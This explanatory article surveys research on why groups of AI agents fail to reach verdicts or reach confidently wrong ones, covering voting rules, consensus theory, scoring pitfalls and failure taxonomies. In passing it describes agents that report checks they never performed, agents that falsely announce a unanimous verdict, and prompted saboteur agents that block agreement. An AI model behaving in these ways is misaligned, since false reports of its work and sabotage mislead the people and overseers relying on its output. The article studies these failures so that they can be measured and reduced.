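# How groups of AI agents fail: undecided outcomes and confident wrong verdicts

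## What are the two ways a group of AI agents can fail to settle a question?

A multi-agent system is software in which several large language models, or several copies of one model, exchange text while working on a shared task. Developers build such systems hoping that a group will catch mistakes that a single model makes. The research is young. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of systems whose agents argue a question over several rounds. Of those studies, 14 date from 2023 and 70 from 2025, even though the search stopped in July 2025.

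A group of AI agents trying to settle a question can end without a usable answer, or it can deliver a wrong answer that looks settled. Fixing one of these failures tends to make the other worse. Requiring more agreement before accepting an answer usually lets fewer wrong answers through, but it leaves more questions open.

### Agents, committees and pipelines

An agent is a language model with a role, a prompt (its written instructions) and sometimes tools such as web search. Other agents or a program use its output. Researcher, a feature of Microsoft's Copilot, is a deployed example. According to Microsoft's help pages, it gathers, analyses and summarises information from the web and a user's work files.

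In a committee, several agents answer the same question and some procedure combines their answers into one. SpaceXSI, the developer of the Grok models, offers a beta feature that loosely fits this description. According to SpaceXSI's *Multi Agent*, a query launches 4 or 16 agents that discuss it, and a leader agent writes the final answer. The fit is loose because the agents also divide the research among themselves. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes Council, which puts one question to an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model and has a third model summarise where the two reports agree and diverge. Council is not quite a committee, because the user receives two reports and a summary and has to decide on the answer.

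A pipeline arranges agents in stages, each working on the output of an earlier one. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a pipeline for checking proposed changes to software. Agents search for bugs in parallel, verify the bugs they find to filter out false alarms, and rank the remaining ones by severity. A human still decides whether to approve the change.

A group's verdict is the single answer or action it returns, and its aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the agents' separate answers into that verdict. Research systems often use a vote. Commercial products may leave the verdict to one agent's judgement. In OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, for example, a root agent hands out work, waits for the results and writes one final answer.

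### One contract clause, two rules

Suppose a company asks three agents whether a clause in a contract is valid. Two answer yes and one answers no.

The committee returns "valid" under a majority rule and no answer under a unanimity rule. Both are k-of-n rules, which accept an answer when at least k of n agents support it. Here k is 2 for the majority rule and 3 for the unanimity rule. Motger and colleagues found that, among 97 debate designs with a stated rule, 46.4% take a majority vote and 20.6% require the agents to reach a unanimous answer.

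Either rule can serve the company badly. Under the majority rule, the agents give a wrong verdict if the clause is invalid, and the company may sign without learning that one of the three objected. If the clause is valid, the unanimity rule keeps the company from getting a correct answer that two agents had found, perhaps on the day the contract had to go out. Each rule looks sensible in the opposite case, and the company can't tell from the votes which case it is in.

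Two measures help distinguish these cases. The decision rate is the share of all cases on which the group returns a verdict, and the unanimity rule lowers it. Coverage is how often the set of candidate answers contains the correct one. With a yes-yes-no split, the correct answer is among the candidates whether or not the clause is valid, so a better aggregation rule could in principle pick it out. If all three agents answer yes about an invalid clause, a rule that chooses among their answers cannot return the right one and can at best decline to give a verdict.

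### How a group ends up undecided

An undecided outcome is a run that ends with no usable verdict although the task required one. The simplest form is a timeout, when the agents reach a limit on rounds or time. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) built a game that can time out. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents broadcast a proposal with a reason, then vote on whether to stop. The run ends when two thirds vote to stop or after 50 rounds. No agent benefits from choosing one number over another. Even so, with two small models (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) and no saboteur, only 41.6% of runs ended in a valid agreement.

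A group can also tie. Three agents cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, but four can, and so can three if one of them answers "valid in part". Agents can also switch endlessly, each changing its answer in response to the others. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list such conversational loops among the ways communication between agents breaks down. Designers usually prevent them by capping the number of rounds, so the group times out instead. In 4% of the designs surveyed by Motger and colleagues, the agents try for a collective answer, and if they tie or run out of rounds, a judge agent decides alone.

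A group can also fail to decide for reasons that have little to do with disagreement. Two agents can wait for each other. One needs to know which country's law governs the contract before it can interpret a clause, while the other needs that interpretation to work out which law governs. An agent can also return an answer the program can't read, such as two paragraphs on good faith instead of "yes" or "no". Or every agent can reply "unknown", and a poorly written program might record this as a consensus even though the company still has no answer.

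Abstention can look like an undecided outcome from outside, but it is a deliberate refusal to return a verdict under a rule set in advance. If the company's procedure is to return no verdict and send the clause to a lawyer when the agents split, then returning no verdict after a yes-yes-no split is abstention, and sending the clause to the lawyer is escalation. If the procedure has no such rule and the program simply stops, the same three answers produce an undecided outcome. When the agents all answer "unknown", the classification likewise depends on whether the procedure provides for that answer and whether the case is then passed on.

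### Wrong verdicts, and what "confident" means

A wrong verdict can come from a wrong majority, as when two of the three agents misread the clause and outvote the one that read it correctly, or from a wrong consensus, in which all the agents agree on an incorrect answer. In pipelines, it can also come from an agent reporting work it did not do. For example, an agent assigned to check the clause against recent case law outputs "checked, no conflicts" without opening any cases, and the agent that drafts the advice relies on that report.

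Agents can reach a wrong consensus through conformity or through shared weaknesses. An agent conforms when it changes its answer because others hold a different one, without new evidence. Reid and colleagues warn that conformity leads agents to reinforce each other's errors, creating a "dangerous false consensus". Even without discussion, agents built on similar models may share a weakness and independently get the same clause wrong. Error correlation is the degree to which agents are wrong on the same cases. Researchers measure it either on the errors themselves or on the models' hidden scores for each answer, and the two measurements are not interchangeable.

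A wrong verdict does the most damage when it looks certain, but people use "confident" in at least three senses here. It can refer to the vote margin, so that 3–0 is more confident than 2–1. It can refer to a probability that the agents state, such as "95% sure". Or it can mean that the system returns a verdict or acts on it without any warning. A verdict can easily be confident in one sense but not another. Three agents can all answer yes while each puts the probability of yes at 60%, and two agents who are each 95% sure can outvote a third.

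A confident wrong verdict is an incorrect verdict presented with signs of certainty and no warning. The margin and the stated probability can provide those signs only if the product shows them to the user. By default, the Grok feature returns only the leader agent's answer and the calls to search and other tools. According to SpaceXSI, the other agents' reasoning and outputs stay encrypted, and the response includes them only if a developer turns on a setting. If the leader's answer omits a disagreement, a 2–1 split may look the same to the reader as a 3–0 agreement. Council instead shows disagreements but leaves the reader to resolve them.

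### Safety, liveness and the conditions for consensus

Computer scientists met these two problems long before language models, in networks of machines that had to agree on a value, and their terms fit AI agents well. Manolios and Trefler, in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, credit the distinction to Leslie Lamport. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. (Safety in this sense is much narrower than "AI safety".) Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a blog post about a language for specifying such systems, uses traffic lights as an example. Green in both directions at once violates safety, and a light stuck on red violates liveness.

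For the contract committee, "it never returns a wrong verdict" is a safety property and "it eventually returns a verdict" is a liveness property. Either is easy to achieve alone, but achieving both is hard. A committee that never answers is never wrong, since a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as noted in the newsletter Computer Things. The committee could also guarantee an answer by tossing a coin, but that answer might be wrong. In *Defining liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) showed that every property of a program's runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The company wants a correct verdict eventually, which requires both "no wrong verdict" and "some verdict".

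Formally, an unfinished run can show that a safety property has been violated, but not that a liveness property has. A safety violation happens at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the run. For liveness, every unfinished run α has some continuation β such that the whole run αβ satisfies the property, so the agents might still agree in the next round, however many rounds have failed. Observers therefore cannot distinguish a slow group from a stuck one, and they need a deadline to detect a failure.

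A requirement to reach a verdict within 50 rounds is strictly a safety property, because any violation occurs at a definite point, the end of round 50. The online encyclopedia WordDisk notes that this holds for any fixed bound. Berdoz and colleagues nevertheless call their timeouts a loss of liveness. This loose usage does little harm if the limit is reported with the result, since a group that hasn't settled after 50 rounds might have done so by round 60.

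Classical theory defines consensus by three conditions, which Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, set out as follows:

- **Validity:** if a correct process decides on a value, a correct process proposed that value.
- **Agreement:** any two correct processes that decide, decide on the same value.
- **Termination:** every correct process eventually decides.

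A process is any participating machine or program, here an agent. A process is "correct" if it follows the protocol and does not break down, whether or not its answer is true.

An undecided outcome is a failure of termination, and so of liveness. *Byzantine* agents are those that malfunction or commit sabotage. In theory, an algorithm for reaching agreement is guaranteed to exist when N ≥ 3B + 1, where N is the number of agents and B is the number that are Byzantine. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that prompted language-model agents can fail to agree even when N is well above this minimum. The guarantee applies only to agents running a suitable algorithm, which a prompt asking them to agree does not provide.

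If all three agents answer yes about an invalid clause, they are wrong but still meet every condition for consensus. Validity holds because an agent that followed the protocol proposed yes, agreement holds because all three decided on yes, and termination holds because all three have decided. Validity rules out a value that no correct participant put forward, but it doesn't test whether the value is true. In the number game, for example, validity requires only that the final number be one of the honest agents' starting numbers, and no number is the true one. Berdoz and colleagues found that invalid consensus was rare, but that finding doesn't show how often agents agree on something false.

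In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer an arithmetic question with 17, 17 and 13, and the majority is wrong. After the agents exchange their reasoning, the answers become 13, 17 and 13. A system that stopped one round earlier would have returned 17. Ruan and colleagues therefore replace the classical validity condition with a stricter one. For some majority of the agents, the output must be at least as good as the best solution any of them would have produced alone. A function called a "quality oracle" scores the solutions, but no agent has access to it, so the condition defines a sound verdict without giving a running committee any way to check that it has reached one. Their model also assumes that an agent that sees a better solution can improve its own to match, which does not hold when agents conform to a wrong majority.

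### Why an undecided outcome is easier to notice

A timer can detect a timeout, and a few lines of code can detect a tie or an answer outside the permitted list. Detecting a wrong verdict directly requires knowing the right answer, and a company asking whether its clause is valid doesn't know it. A monitor, meaning a program or model that watches a run and raises a warning before or after the verdict, usually doesn't know the answer either, but it can look for indirect signs of trouble. People waiting for a verdict will also eventually complain if none arrives, but they stop waiting once they receive one, even if it is wrong.

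There are exceptions on both sides. If a program treats every case without a verdict as "valid" by default, no one sees the stall, and the result may be a confident wrong verdict. Some wrong verdicts are discovered within minutes, for example when the agents' code fails to run.

In Anthropic's Code Review, incorrect findings are easier to notice than missed bugs. Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but they can't mark a bug that every agent missed, because it produces no finding. The system flags something in 31% of changes under 50 lines. In the other 69%, the engineer sees no findings, whether the change is clean or all the agents overlooked a bug.

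## How are the two failures measured?

Researchers count wrong verdicts by testing groups on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. They can then sort every run into right, wrong or undecided. Many published scores use only the categories right and wrong, so readers can't tell how often a group failed to decide.

### Counting right, wrong and undecided cases

Let R, W and U be the numbers of right, wrong and undecided cases among N cases, so that R + W + U = N. Accuracy, the usual benchmark score, is R / N. Three other rates keep the two failures apart:

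- the decision rate, (R + W) / N
- the wrong-verdict rate over all cases, W / N
- the error rate among decided cases, W / (R + W)

An abstention also counts towards U, but it is worth recording separately because a clause that goes straight to a lawyer is usually less of a problem than one that sits in a stopped program until somebody notices.

Suppose two groups of agents, X and Y, each judge the same 1,000 clauses.

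| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 780 |
| Wrong | 100 | 20 |
| Undecided | 0 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 78% |
| Decision rate | 100% | 80% |
| Wrong-verdict rate | 10% | 2% |
| Error rate among decided cases | 10% | 2.5% |

X has the higher accuracy, but a verdict from Y is much more likely to be right. Which group the company should use depends on what the failures cost. If a wrong verdict costs c_W, an undecided case costs c_U and a right verdict costs nothing, the total loss is

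loss = c_W × W + c_U × U.

X loses 100 c_W, and Y loses 20 c_W + 200 c_U. Y is therefore the better choice when a wrong verdict costs more than 2.5 times as much as an undecided case (80 c_W > 200 c_U). Suppose a lawyer charges €200 to settle each undecided clause. If a wrong verdict costs €400, X loses €40,000 and Y loses €48,000, but if it costs €1,000, X loses €100,000 and Y loses €60,000.

The threshold of 2.5 is the number of extra clauses Y leaves undecided for each wrong verdict it avoids. If Y consists of the same agents as X under a stricter voting rule, that rule left undecided 80 clauses that X had judged wrongly and 120 that X had judged correctly.

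Ranking groups by accuracy also treats a wrong verdict and an undecided case as equally bad, because accuracy equals 1 − (W + U) / N. The error rate among decided cases ignores undecided cases. A group that answered one easy question correctly and left the other 999 undecided would have an error rate of zero, so the error rate means little without the decision rate.

The formula treats every wrong verdict as equally harmful. But a mistake about a liability cap does more harm than one about the format of invoices, and a mistake that arrives with a warning may do little harm because someone checks it. To count confident wrong verdicts, a researcher therefore has to split W into verdicts with a warning and verdicts without one.

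### How common scoring hides undecided cases

Code that counts votes can hide a tie. Python's standard function for finding the most common value, for example, returns whichever tied value came first. If four agents split 2–2 on a clause, the "majority" verdict then depends on the order in which they answered, and the log records the result as an ordinary decision.

Some experiments rule out undecided outcomes by design. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had agents debate benchmark questions for up to five rounds. If the agents still disagreed, a separate moderator model chose the final answer, so a stalled debate counted as either right or wrong. In 46.3% of debates, at least one agent gave no definite answer at some point, which the researchers recorded as UNKNOWN. About half the time, the same agent still had no answer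 in the next round. Not all UNKNOWN replies reflect doubt, since 36.9% were blank, but the final scores don't show any of them.

Scoring can also count an unreadable answer as a wrong one. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MASLab*, reran more than 20 published methods, most of them multi-agent, under common conditions and looked into why some runs failed. One of the systems, AgentVerse, begins by asking a model to recruit a team of agents and list them in a fixed format. If the model gets the format wrong, the system may never produce a final answer. Huang and colleagues call this a format error. It is an undecided outcome, although an accuracy score makes it look like a mistake about the question. They sorted AgentVerse's failures on three benchmarks, using the model Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct:

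| Benchmark | Wrong answers | Format errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 79.66% | 22.34% | 102.00% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 47.11% | 52.89% | 100.00% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 42.56% | 57.44% | 100.00% |

The first row must contain an error, because its shares add up to more than 100%. Changing one digit would fix it, giving either 77.66% wrong answers or 20.34% format errors. Either way, format errors make up about a fifth of the failures on GPQA-Diamond, compared with more than half on the other two benchmarks.

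Huang and colleagues picked this case because AgentVerse had done unusually badly with small models, so the shares are probably higher than in a typical system. They do report similar problems in two other methods. The table also covers only failed runs, so readers can't calculate the decision rate without the number of successes.

Sometimes the group reaches a verdict but the scoring program fails to read it. With the larger model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, AgentVerse scored 79.0% on MATH when a language model extracted its final answers and compared them with the correct ones, but only 25.6% when a rule matched the text mechanically. Huang and colleagues found over 98% agreement with human judgement for the scoring methods that used a language model, but at most 65% for the mechanical rules. The lost points have little to do with AgentVerse's mathematical ability, but they would matter in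 practice if the program that receives the verdict were as strict as the mechanical rule, because a verdict that the program can't use leaves the case undecided.

Error tables can also blur the distinction by mixing outcomes with causes. Huang and colleagues examined OWL-Roleplaying, a system that uses tools such as web search, on the GAIA benchmark for AI assistants. Running on GPT-4.1, it failed on 66% of the tasks. The researchers attribute 36.7% of those failures to wrong final answers and 45.0% to errors in using tools. A failed web search might leave the agents with no answer or lead them to guess, so readers can't tell from the "tool error" category how many of these runs were wrong and how many were undecided.

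### Building a list of failure modes

Outcome counts show how often groups fail but not how those failures happened. To find out, researchers read traces, the full logs of what the agents wrote and did, and label the failures they see. The best-known taxonomy, or organised list of such labels, is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025).

Six experts first read 150 traces from five systems without a predefined list of failures. They described what went wrong and compared cases until further traces yielded nothing new. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this. Three annotators then tested the definitions in three rounds. In each round, they independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the list. The final list had 14 failure modes, and the annotators reached an agreement of κ = 0.88.

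Cohen's kappa, κ, measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two careless annotators who usually tick "absent" will agree often.

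Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, a language model, to label the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems. It matched the experts on 94% of labels, but κ was only 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported were not in the experts' labels. The κ of 0.88 therefore applies to people who had discussed 15 traces together, while most of the published labels come from o1, which is somewhat less reliable. Neither κ value shows that the list is complete or that a labelled behaviour caused a run to fail.

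The list sorts failure modes into three groups by where the problem arises: in the system's design, in coordination between agents, or in checking the result. These groups don't correspond to undecided and wrong outcomes, but five of the modes fairly clearly suggest one or the other.

| MAST mode | Share | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | Undecided |
| Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% | Undecided |
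| Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% | Wrong verdict |
| Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% | Wrong verdict |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | Usually a wrong verdict |
| Nine other modes | 48.5% | Either |

An agent that keeps repeating steps, or doesn't notice that it has finished, may run until a limit cuts it off. Poor checking lets errors through. The ChatDev system, for example, wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review, but nobody had tested it against the rules of chess, and it broke when run. Stopping early can cause either failure, because the group might hand over a half-finished answer or none at all. The other nine modes, which include drifting off the task and withholding information, can also cause either one.

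The shares appear to be percentages of all the failures labelled. They add up to 100%, even though *MAD*, the published dataset, has a separate yes-or-no label for each failure mode and one run can have several. The 15.7% for repeated steps therefore doesn't mean that agents repeated steps in 15.7% of runs.

MAST also reflects the systems its makers studied. Most of the traces come from GPT-4o and other models released by early 2025. Most of the systems divide a job among specialised roles, so the list fits pipelines better than voting committees. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that all these systems share a workspace and a central controller. Several MAST failure modes, including the most common one, repeated steps, don't arise when each agent keeps a private context.

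Wrong verdicts can also be hard to classify. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) maps three case studies onto MAST. In one, a minority of agents had the correct answer but gave way under criticism, which fits the coordination group. In another, a pipeline turned thin evidence into a confident probability, which fits poor checking. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint between their views, and no single failure mode fits cleanly.

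### What 3,211 failed debates contained

Pitre and colleagues built a taxonomy specifically for committees. They ran 7,300 tasks from eight benchmarks covering medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects, usually with three, five or seven agents. The agents were models that anyone can download, ranging in size from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. In the first round of a standard debate, each agent answered alone. In later rounds, it saw the others' answers, reasons and stated confidence before revising its own answer. Of the 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with the wrong answer, and the researchers kept the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

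Language models did most of the labelling. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each failed run and proposed short tags for what had gone wrong, each with evidence from the trace. The researchers had already set six broad categories. Their software sorted the tags into these categories, merged near-duplicates and grouped any leftover tags to check whether a label was missing.

Premature consensus, the result most relevant to wrong verdicts, appeared in 1,913 of the 3,211 runs (59.6%). In these runs, the agents settled on an answer early, or followed the majority, without checking it independently. Oscillating consensus, in which the group kept switching or splitting between answers, appeared in 834 runs (26.0%). A run can have both labels.

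The experiment counted all 834 runs as wrong answers, not as undecided outcomes, even though oscillation resembles the endless switching that leaves a committee undecided. When the agents never settled, the rules had a moderator decide for them. Without that rule, some runs would have ended with no verdict, but the published figures don't include that number.

Agents were also confident in debates that ended wrongly, so their confidence scores gave little warning of an error. In the final round, they rated their confidence at an average of 89.3 out of 100 when the debate ended wrongly and 93.1 when it ended correctly. Confidence rose by 10.5 points during the wrong debates, compared with 5.5 in the correct ones.

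Pitre and colleagues checked their labels by having three people read each of 200 randomly chosen failed runs. Before seeing the taxonomy, the readers described the problems in their own words, and 93.4% of the errors they described matched one of its detailed labels. They then applied the taxonomy, and their agreement on the detailed labels was 0.73 by the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number that at least one of them used. This measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, so the score isn't comparable with MAST's κ of 0.88.

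The automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.84 against the readers' agreed labels. F1 penalises both missed and false labels. For the six broad categories, the score was 0.91, so the software labels failed debates much as people do. But every debate in this check had failed, and people who expect to find a cause of failure may see one in behaviour they would overlook in a successful debate.

### What a sample of failed runs cannot show

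Finding premature consensus in 59.6% of failed debates doesn't show that it makes debates fail, because it may be just as common in successful ones. Pitre and colleagues therefore examined 500 successful debates of more than one round. They found at least one error in 91.2% of these too, with an average of 2.4 errors per debate.

Some errors, such as faulty reasoning, were equally common in successful and failed debates (35% of each). Others differed sharply. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones, and oscillating consensus in 14.4% and 28.7%. The 71% figure is higher than 59.6% because the comparison leaves out the coding tasks and reweights the rest.

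Pitre and colleagues used different prompts to label the failed and successful debates. For the failed debates, they told the labelling model that the run had failed and asked what had contributed to the failure. For the successful ones, they withheld the outcome and asked the model to list any errors it could support with a quotation. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the prompts, and the researchers say they interpret only large differences for this reason. Premature consensus seems to qualify, since it was 3.5 times as common in failed debates.

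Their own data give reason to doubt even that gap. For an experiment on early warnings, they collected 304 debates in pairs, one right and one wrong on the same question, and a model labelled all of them without knowing the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between right and wrong debates. Pairing helps control for difficulty, since hard questions may produce both more premature consensus and more wrong answers. However, this second set is smaller and uses a slightly different definition of premature consensus. When the researchers repeated the labelling, the two rounds agreed on 81.2% of debates (κ = 0.62). The two comparisons can't show how much of the original gap came from the prompts and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

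The difference matters a lot for using premature consensus as a warning sign. Suppose half of all debates fail. If premature consensus occurs in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, a debate with premature consensus has a 78% chance of having failed (0.71 / 0.91). If it is equally common in both, the chance is 50%, the same as for any debate.

Selecting failed runs can also remove cases a study needs. Pitre and colleagues left 332 wrong runs out of their taxonomy because those runs ended after one round. Agents that agreed at once were right 82.1% of the time, but the excluded runs were wrong consensuses reached without visible dissent, which makes them some of the most confident wrong verdicts in the experiment.

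Changing one feature of a group and counting outcomes over all its runs gives better evidence about causes. Pitre and colleagues did this, using the same questions for each set-up. On two benchmarks that require combining several facts, letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Putting a supervisor in charge reduced oscillation but not the overall failure rate. They also followed answers from round to round and found that wrong initial majorities usually stayed wrong.

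## Why do committees fail to decide, and what brings them to a decision?

A committee can fail to decide even when its agents have no reason to disagree. In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, the agents could settle on any agent's starting number, yet most runs without saboteurs ended with no valid agreement. Committees that judge real questions can also stall when agents refuse to give up a position or when discussion breaks up an existing majority.

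Designers have tried filters, stopping rules, fresh voters and compromise proposals, and several of these bring more groups to a decision. But agents can agree more often without being right more often, and some of the experiments had no right answer to check against.

### Agreeing on a number

An ordinary program could win the number game easily. Every agent sees every proposal, so if all of them switched to the lowest number, they would agree after one round and could vote to stop. Berdoz and colleagues gave their agents no such rule. The prompt told each agent to look at what most agents were proposing and to propose a value that would help the group agree. Since the starting numbers are random, often no number is clearly the most popular at first, and each agent has to guess which number the others will choose.

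A run can also fail to reach a decision even when the agents agree on a number. If all of them propose 23 but only half vote to stop, the vote falls short of the required two thirds and the run times out.

Berdoz and colleagues varied the model, the prompt and the size of the group, with no saboteurs present:

| Setting | Runs ending in valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
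| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible saboteurs | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt without the warning | 75.4% |
| Both models, 4 agents | 46.6% |
| Both models, 16 agents | 33.3% |

The choice of model mattered most. The overall success rate of 41.6% averages one model that usually failed and another that succeeded two times out of three, so it is a poor guide to agents in general. Both models are small, and the gap between them suggests that stronger ones would do better, though two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

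The warning about saboteurs lowered the success rate even though there were none. Groups that weren't warned also took about half as long to agree. Perhaps an agent that suspects sabotage is slower to trust that matching numbers mean real agreement, so it keeps voting to continue. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the comparison is between a warning and a reassurance. Berdoz and colleagues describe the prompt without the warning as leaving out any mention of saboteurs, but the wording they print assures the agents that there are none. A prompt that left them out might produce results somewhere in between.

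The number of runs is also unclear. Berdoz and colleagues report 600, but 25 runs for each of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and group size would make 300. The difference between the two models is large enough to be statistically significant with either count, but the drop from 4 agents to 16 would be borderline with 300 runs.

In a second experiment, Berdoz and colleagues added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents running on Qwen3-14B. Even one saboteur sharply reduced the success rate, almost always by preventing a decision. The stopping rule gave saboteurs some of this power because it required votes from two thirds of all agents, including the saboteurs. With four saboteurs among twelve agents, stopping took eight votes, so if no saboteur voted to stop, one hesitant honest agent could keep the game going.

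### When agents hold on to their positions

Unlike agents in the number game, which have no reason to prefer one number, jurors have positions to defend. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) gave twelve agents the characters and the murder case from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. The agents voted after every twelve turns of discussion, and only a unanimous vote produced a verdict. If three votes in a row brought no change, the program declared a hung jury.

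The jurors failed to reach a verdict in 17 of 18 runs. Half the runs used GPT-4o and half used Llama-4-Scout. The GPT-4o jurors changed about one vote per run, whatever their instructions. The Llama jurors averaged two changes per run in the standard version and six when prompted to weigh all the evidence fairly and to update their position if a counter-argument was sound. The one verdict, an acquittal, came from Llama jurors whose prompts didn't assign them a starting vote.

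Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The experiment can't establish this because it has only three runs per setting and compares only two models, which differ in many other ways. Ersoz also acknowledges that OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4o's training.

The prompts may explain much of the deadlock more simply. They gave each juror a personality and a list of arguments, and two of the three versions also assigned a starting vote. One prompt describes its juror as "absolutely certain the boy is guilty". If an agent with that prompt never changes its vote, it may just be following instructions.

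A majority rule would have ended the deadlock, but with a guilty verdict, the opposite of the film's. Six of the GPT-4o runs began at 11–1 for guilty, and so few votes changed that at least eight jurors must still have been voting guilty at the end of each. Ersoz didn't score verdicts as right or wrong, and the case has no official answer. But anyone who thinks the film's jury got it right would conclude that the unanimity rule prevented six wrong verdicts.

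Some jurors, mostly Llama ones, also announced a unanimous verdict when the jury hadn't reached one. They wrote stage directions in which the jurors left the room, and ended with "THE END". Ersoz's program counted votes, so these announcements had no effect. A system that took its verdict from the last message would have reported a hung jury as unanimous.

### When discussion breaks up a majority

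Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answer 500 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. At first, the committee had no majority answer on 0.4% of questions. Each agent then read the other two agents' answers and reasoning and answered again. After this one round of discussion, the committee had no majority answer on 15.2%.

On MedThink-Bench, a harder set of medical questions with more answer options, the rate rose from 5.6% to 14.2%. When Wang and Yang repeated the debate with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 of those questions, only 2% ended without a majority. The large increase may therefore be specific to one model.

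Wang and Yang's explanation, that agents adopt each other's answers without adopting the reasoning, can't be complete. If two agents answer A and one answers B, and each then picks A or B, one answer will always have at least two votes. The group can lose its majority only if an agent gives a third answer or no readable answer. Some of the 15.2% may therefore be formatting failures, like those that Huang and colleagues found in AgentVerse.

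A stricter format removed nearly all these cases. Wang and Yang told each agent to back every claim with a named medical fact and to say whether it agreed with specific claims by the others. They also told agents to change an answer only after seeing better evidence or finding a factual error. Under these rules, the share of exam questions without a majority after discussion fell back to 0.4%.

The strict format made the agents more decisive but not more accurate. The committee scored 84.2% after ordinary discussion and 81.4% with the strict format, a difference that could be chance.

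The score of 84.2% is puzzling. An independent vote without discussion scored 83.8%, so losing the majority on 76 questions seems not to have lowered accuracy. If those 76 counted as wrong, the committee must have been right on 421 of the other 424, which is hard to believe. More likely, the scoring left them out or picked one of the tied answers. If it left them out, the committee returned a correct verdict on only about 71% of all the questions, and discussion did considerable damage that doesn't show in the accuracy score.

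### Discarding extreme values

When agents are choosing a number, one remedy is to discard the extreme proposals. Suppose four agents propose 10, 12, 14 and 50, and one of them may be a saboteur. A plain average gives 21.5, and a saboteur could raise it further by proposing a larger number. A filter drops the lowest and highest values, 10 and 50, and averages the other two to get 13.

If up to B agents may be saboteurs, the filter drops the B lowest and B highest values. The remaining values all lie within the range of the honest proposals, so a saboteur can shift the result only within that range.

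Averaging proposals of 12 and 14 gives 13, which would be an invalid agreement in the number game of Berdoz and colleagues because nobody proposed it. That hardly matters if the proposals are estimates of a repair bill. But if they are the numbers of two contract clauses, their average is useless, and a committee choosing between "valid" and "invalid" has nothing to average.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* applies the filter to a version of the number game with 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. The agents play a fixed number of rounds without voting on when to stop, and they succeed if all the honest agents hold the same number at the end. The program removes the extreme proposals before each agent sees the list. It doesn't calculate an average, so each agent chooses its own next number.

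Without the filter, more time didn't help groups with many saboteurs. No group with six saboteurs agreed, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With the filter, nearly all groups agreed within 10 rounds. Each setting had only 10 to 30 runs, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The filter also helped when there were no saboteurs. Removing six values from each end raised the success rate from 60% to 100% over ten runs. With 15 agents, this leaves only two or three numbers from the middle of the range, so every agent sees nearly the same short list. Part of the benefit may come from giving agents fewer numbers to choose from, which would also explain why the filter worked when there were more saboteurs than the theoretical limit allows.

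The saboteurs were easy to filter out because their prompts told them to push towards the ends of the range. The paper acknowledges that a saboteur that proposed plausible numbers from the middle could get past the filter.

This experiment measured only agreement, since no number was correct. When there is a correct number, the filter can remove it before the other agents see it. Suppose the four agents were estimating the penalty for late delivery, and only the agent that answered 50 had noticed a clause that raises the penalty. The filter would remove 50, the only correct answer.

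### Waiting for a stable answer

Ruan and colleagues address a different risk, stopping on a majority that won't last. Their system accepts an answer only when at least α agents hold it for β rounds in a row. In their arithmetic example, the majority shifts from 17 to 13. With α and β both set to 2, the system avoids wrongly accepting 17, because 17 has enough support for only one round. The count then restarts for 13, and the system accepts 13 if it keeps its majority for another round.

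The system also saves time by canceling the remaining agents once enough have given a stable answer. The saving could be large, because on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. Ruan and colleagues report that accuracy stayed within 2.5% of the methods they compared against, so their evidence supports the rule as a way to get similar answers sooner.

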